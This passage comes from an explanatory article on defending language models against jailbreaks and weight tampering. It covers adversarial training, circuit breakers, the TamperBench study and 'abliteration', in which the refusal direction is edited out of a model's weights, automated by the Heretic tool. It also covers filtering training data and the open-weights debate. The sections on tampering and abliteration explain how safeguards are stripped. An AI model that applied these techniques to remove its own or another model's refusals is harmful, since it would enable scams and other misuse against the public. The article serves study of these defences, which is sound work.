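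Schwinn had also worked on the rival method, CAT, but the re-evaluation doesn't favour it, because unlimited vectors defeat CAT too. The re-evaluation also doesn't overturn the results for text triggers, which matter more to a company that hosts a model and accepts only text. Schwinn and Geisler call the embedding attack unrealistically strong for closed models.

### Work since 2024

Later research has mostly tried to improve protection against text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several of the results. MixAT, from 2025, adds some real text attacks to continuous training and takes about as long to run as CAT. Another 2025 study gives theoretical and experimental evidence that training on triggers of one length protects against much longer ones. According to that study, the trigger length a model can withstand grows with the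 square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would quadruple it.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on vectors that match no text helps a model resist text attacks, a question the earlier papers left open. It bases its analysis on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and derives an extra penalty term that improves the training.

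### Only harmful requests

Nobody tested these defences for toxicity or bias, either by scoring the protected models' replies for abuse or by comparing how they treated different groups. Xhonneux, Zou, Schwinn and their colleagues all counted how often the models complied with requests from HarmBench, and Sheshadri and colleagues used similar requests of their own. Schwinn and Geisler use "toxic" to mean harmful when they describe requests.

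Training a model to resist one kind of harm may not protect it against others. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one of six categories of harm at a time, the models were best protected against that category, and their resistance to the others depended on how similar those were to it. A developer who wanted to prevent abuse would probably need to include abusive text in training.

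The two-level method could also apply to bias, though this would be harder. For an ambiguous BBQ question, the safe reply is "unknown" and the unwanted reply is the name of the targeted group. The inner step could look for the perturbation that makes the name most likely, and the outer step could train the model to abstain. Questions whose passage supplies the answer would replace ordinary requests, so that the model doesn't learn to abstain whenever a question mentions a minority. An evaluator would have to check for this, because the refusal tests above don't measure whether needless refusals affect some groups more than others.

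### What a holder of the weights can undo

Adversarial training and circuit breakers assume that the attacker changes the input or the internal state but not the weights. However, anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. Several newer defences try to withstand retraining by changing the attack simulated during training. TAR, for example, simulates an attacker's retraining and adjusts the weights so that this retraining does less damage.

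In August 2026, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) announced that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. In the study, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering, most of which retrain the model, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness. To exclude attacks that badly damage the model's general abilities, they kept only results where its score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

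Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Training on harmful examples phrased to set the model's goals against each other was usually the most effective attack, averaging 0.84. The embedding attack had comparatively mild effects on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whereas Schwinn and colleagues had earlier found that their attack did at least as well as retraining. Hossain and colleagues tuned the retraining far more thoroughly and marked down vague or unconvincing replies, so their comparison is a better guide to what a determined attacker would choose.

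Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added protection, including circuit breakers and a form of latent adversarial training. Four of them ended up about as harmful as the unprotected model. The fifth, TAR, had a worst score 0.12 lower and still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the unprotected model. But even before any attack, TAR scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised TAR's score only to 24%.

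The defences did better against weaker attacks. The researchers simulated an attacker who retrains the model for at most 64 steps on data of which 2% is harmful. When tuned against this attack, a method called Booster cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help a business that retrains a model on its own documents and accidentally includes harmful material. The researchers tuned two defences in this way, but after full-strength retraining, models protected by any version of either one still had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

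Most of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, although smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave equally poor results. The university's announcement mentions disinformation and scam e-mails among the dangers. The experiment measured answers to harmful requests, so it doesn't show how easily tampering produces abuse aimed at a group or biased summaries of job applicants.

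*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that tests like these are incomplete because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal states, which takes much less effort than retraining and leaves the weights unchanged. A defence would have to withstand all three kinds of attack.

### Editing out refusals

The quickest way to change a model permanently needs no training examples of bad behaviour. Arditi and colleagues stopped models from refusing by removing the refusal direction from their internal state as they ran. Someone with the weights can get the same effect by editing each layer so that it can no longer write along that direction. People call this "abliteration". Like a retrained model, the edited model works in any ordinary program.

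A tool called Heretic now automates the edit. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded those models 13 million times. The Irish Times carried the 2026 report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The figures are Weidmann's own, and one person can account for many downloads. Financial Times reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without special hardware. Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

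The 2026 NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, carried by WXXI News, counted more than 6,000 such models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. CBS News later found over 8,000. People NPR interviewed mentioned legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police. Weidmann objects to a few large companies deciding what a model may say. According to NPR, the AI security company Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum recommending Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls.

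Anyone who only wants a model to stop refusing therefore has little reason to optimise embeddings. The edit is less useful for producing bias. An edited model will accept more requests to insult a group, but the edit contains no instruction to favour anyone, and a model can agree to compare two groups without disparaging either, as GPT-4 did in the tests by Zhao and colleagues.

### Leaving material out of the training data

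A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge to answer them. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful information to give if it stops refusing. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI took this approach with its GPT-OSS models. WXXI News describes early research in which removing text about biological weapons made models less likely to give harmful information on the subject.

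Removing knowledge after training seems to be less durable. Schwinn and colleagues recovered some of the knowledge about Harry Potter that had supposedly been removed from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues tested models from which they had tried to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and hacking. Retraining such a model up to 20 times on the same two examples restored, on average, 75% of the lost performance, or 60% if the removal had included internal perturbations. The models evidently still contained most of the knowledge. If a model had never been trained on the material, an attacker would need to have it already and train the model on it.

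TamperBench does not cover filtering, so its poor results for other defences are not evidence against filtering. In the Financial Times report, Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago objected that a model with no information about a danger may be "naive" and fail to detect malicious use.

Filtering training data works better for some harms than others. Making a nerve agent takes specialised knowledge that appears in relatively few documents. Insults are harder to filter out because they use everyday words, and a model that had never seen abuse would be bad at moderating it. Social bias is harder still, because much of it comes from which words tend to appear together across millions of ordinary sentences. A developer could remove every hateful web page and still have a model that more often describes engineers as men.

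### How open weights help defenders

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter urging governments not to ban open-weight models. According to CBS News, they accepted that the risks were real, but argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said the opposite was at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and several of the signatories release open ones or sell the hardware to run them.

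The history of circuit breakers supports the companies on one point, that releasing weights lets outsiders test defences more thoroughly. Zou and colleagues published their protected models and code, and within about a month Schwinn and Geisler showed that the claim about embedding attacks was wrong. They thanked the original team for making the check possible. Hossain and colleagues also tested protected models that other laboratories had released. Without the weights, outsiders could have tried only text attacks, against which the defences looked strong.

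The companies' argument also depends on fixing flaws, which is harder with open weights. A company that hosts its model can replace it for every user at once. When a developer releases a corrected version of an open-weight model, existing copies of the old version still work, and people who want to exploit the flaw have the least reason to update.
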